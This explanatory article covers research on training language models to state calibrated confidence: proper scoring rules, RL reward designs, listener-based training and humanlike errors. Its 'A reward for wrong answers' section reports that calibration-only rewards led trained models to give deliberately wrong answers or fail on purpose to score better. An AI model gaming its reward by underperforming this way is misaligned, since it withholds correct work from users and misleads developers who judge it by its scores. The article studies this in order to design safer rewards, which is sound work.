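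A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 and 90% with 9. The same threshold applies to a user deciding whether to hand over a question.

To reduce errors, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and withhold its answer if the two versions were inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but judging from the scores, it also lowered the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably prefer the more careful version, yet it ranks lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the version that guesses.

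They also propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. The four leading models they tested withheld more answers when the penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored better by never answering.

### Scoring rules

No single penalty for errors suits all users, because an error harms some more than others. If the model instead states its confidence as a number, each user can apply their own threshold. To train a model to give accurate numbers, developers need a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

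The Brier score is the best-known example. Its penalty is (*c* − *a*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, the penalty is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 100%, the penalty is 0 or 1, and the average is 0.30. If *p* is the true chance of being right, the average penalty is

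*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The table gives average penalties for the same answer under three rules. The plain difference is the unsquared distance between *c* and *a*, and the logarithmic penalty is −ln(*c*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Plain difference | Brier | Logarithmic |
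|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Scoring a model by the plain difference between its stated confidence and the outcome would train it to claim certainty about any answer more likely right than wrong. The other two rules are proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

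*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters using the logarithmic rule, capped to avoid infinite penalties. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Before training, it mostly gave ratings of 8 or more, although only 63% of its answers were right. Training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02. It also raised the AUC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as intended, because the reward applied only to the confidence rating, which the model gave after answering.

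For comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On trivia, the classifier was about as well calibrated as the trained model. This suggests that much of the information was already in the model and that training mainly taught the model to report it.

### A reward for wrong answers

Many developers would prefer to train a model's answers and its confidence at the same time. But if the reward depends only on how accurate its stated confidence is, a model can score better by giving wrong answers. A model that gives its best answer and correctly states 70% confidence has an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while one that gives an answer it can be sure is wrong and states 0% has no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*,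 trained a small model this way, and it ended up with almost no right answers.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) removed the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers by adding one point for a right answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a calibrated model then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² points on average. That is 0.49 points for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberate error, so the model always earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derived the same reward by averaging over every threshold a user might have.

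The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model then earns more by failing on purpose at anything it would probably get wrong. When Tan and colleagues tried this reward on questions about a set of texts, some with relevant texts missing, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model sometimes gave up and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another, so a developer who tested only on the first set would have missed the problem.

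Damani and colleagues used the safe version of the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on similar questions about texts. It was almost as accurate as the same model trained only to answer correctly (62.1% compared with 63.0%), and its calibration error was much lower (0.03 compared with 0.37). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Instructing the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

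Later work refines the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Tan and colleagues built proper scoring rules that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and found that the trained models generally leaned in the expected direction. A developer of a medical assistant could penalize overconfidence more, so that the remaining errors fall on the cautious side.

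### Subjects outside the training

People extend trust from one subject to another, so a model whose confidence is reliable only for trivia could mislead them about medicine. Three of these studies tested models on subjects they had not been trained on.

| Study and training subject | Tested on | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia | Medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
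| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia | Common-sense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Damani and colleagues, questions about texts | Six other question sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | Obscure facts | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

Each arrow points from a comparison model to the model trained for calibration. Damani and colleagues used a comparison model trained only to answer correctly, while the other two comparisons are with the original model.

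Confidence training carried over only partly. The AUC improved in every case but stayed at or below 0.70, compared with 0.86 for Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model on trivia and 0.90 for Wu and colleagues' model on very hard mathematics problems. Calibration on common-sense questions did not improve.

Wu and colleagues describe their model's calibration on obscure facts as comparable to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models' calibration errors were similar, but both were very high, at 0.46 for theirs and 0.45 for Gemini. Their model answered only 6% of these questions correctly, so its error suggests that it stated about 52% confidence on average. A user who took that confidence literally would expect roughly nine times as many right answers as they got. GPT-5's error on the same questions was 0.10, and its AUC was 0.84.

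The effect on accuracy outside the training subject depended on the method. Damani and colleagues' main model, trained on texts, was slightly more accurate on other subjects than one trained only to be right (56.2% against 53.9%). They also trained a version on mathematics after having it imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty. This version was the best calibrated on other subjects, but it answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for a model trained only to be right. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made it lose some of its earlier learning.

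The trained models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how much the strongest models would gain from this training. The studies also measured the confidence numbers but not what people did with them.

### Training against a simulated listener

Most chatbot answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers judge their reliability by tone and detail. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to choose wording that gives readers an accurate sense of how likely an answer is to be correct.

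They had a language model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. Some of its wrong answers came with invented memories, such as having seen a film "on the big screen". A second language model played the listener and decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to rely mainly on how the rest sounded. They then ranked the outcomes:

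- Best were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that the listener rejected, which counted equally.
- Next came a right answer that the listener rejected.
- Worst was a wrong answer that the listener accepted.

Training made the better-ranked answers to each question more likely and the others less likely. Afterwards, the models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong, and sometimes declined to answer. When they were right, they tended to give more detail and sound more authoritative. The simulated listener got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its AUC rose by about 21 percentage points on average across three models.

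Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the method with people, who accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions. They accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and about as many right ones. This is better evidence of a benefit to users than a lower calibration error, because it measures what people did. But the test covered only trivia, which was also the training subject. The researchers found that a model trained on trivia also gave more truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, but they scored that test automatically.

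Listener training makes a model's tone informative again, which could be harmful where the model's confidence is wrong. Readers might learn from trivia questions that a chatbot sounds authoritative only when it is right. If it then sounds just as authoritative when it is wrong about a drug interaction, they have more reason to believe it than they would a chatbot that always sounds the same. Testing with people on unfamiliar subjects is therefore even more important for listener training than for numerical confidence.

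Developers can also change a model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that estimates the confidence of a finished answer, corrects that estimate, and has a language model rewrite the answer to express the corrected confidence. The system can start from different kinds of confidence estimate, including the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. A developer could correct the estimates for a new subject without retraining the model, but would need examples from that subject with known answers.

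### Making errors more humanlike

Training could also bring a model's errors closer to what users already expect. The closest evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the labels that about 50 people had given each picture, instead of a single correct label. If 40 people saw a cat in a blurry picture and 10 saw a dog, the classifier learned to give "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%. These classifiers performed better on pictures from other collections. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted large vision models using people's judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. The adjusted models matched people's choices and uncertainty more closely, and did better on several standard tasks.

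Humanlike training therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But these experiments measured how well the models matched people and didn't test whether people could predict the models' errors. Matching people's uncertainty about pictures is also much easier than matching their difficulties in writing software or planning a trip, for which nobody has collected 50 human attempts at every task.

More humanlike errors can also be harder to catch. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 called error consistency, which is

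*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the share of cases on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. They found that image classifiers of the time had errors in common with one another, but hardly more in common with people than chance would produce.

Someone who checks a model's work catches more of its errors when consistency is low. Suppose a doctor and a model would each misread 100 of the same 1,000 scans, and that the doctor catches the model's error whenever she would have read the scan correctly herself. If their errors are unrelated (*κ* = 0), she misses only 10 of the model's errors. At a consistency of 0.5 she misses 55, and at 1 she misses all 100.

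If she has time to check only some of the scans, however, she can catch more errors by checking the ones that people find hard, provided that the model tends to fail on those. She also needs a way to check them that doesn't depend on her own reading, such as another kind of test, because she is most likely to misread these scans. Humanlike errors are therefore most useful to people who can look things up, run a test or ask an expert, and most dangerous to people who have only their own judgment.

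Ideally, a model would fail on the tasks people find hard but make different mistakes than people do. Its errors would then be easy to predict and to notice, like the parenting chatbot's answer about chicken liver. Training on human labels teaches a model both which tasks people find hard and which mistakes they make. A classifier that learns from Peterson's blurry picture that the case is difficult also learns to mistake the cat for a dog.

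Developers could instead try to give models the abilities that users infer from their successes. The imagined calculus model got 200 of its user's 300 questions right and failed the 100 on single-variable calculus. If developers taught it that subject, it would get all 300 right, and the user's inference would be correct. Making it refuse multivariable calculus would also remove the misleading cue, but the user would then give it only the arithmetic questions, and it would get 100 right. Teaching the missing ability is clearly better where possible, but Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved over its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

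Until a developer fills the gap, accurate confidence would let the model keep its 200 right answers and flag the other 100. Its confidence would have to separate the two kinds of calculus almost perfectly. With an AUC of 0.70, the wrong answer would have the higher confidence in about three out of ten pairs of one wrong and one right answer.
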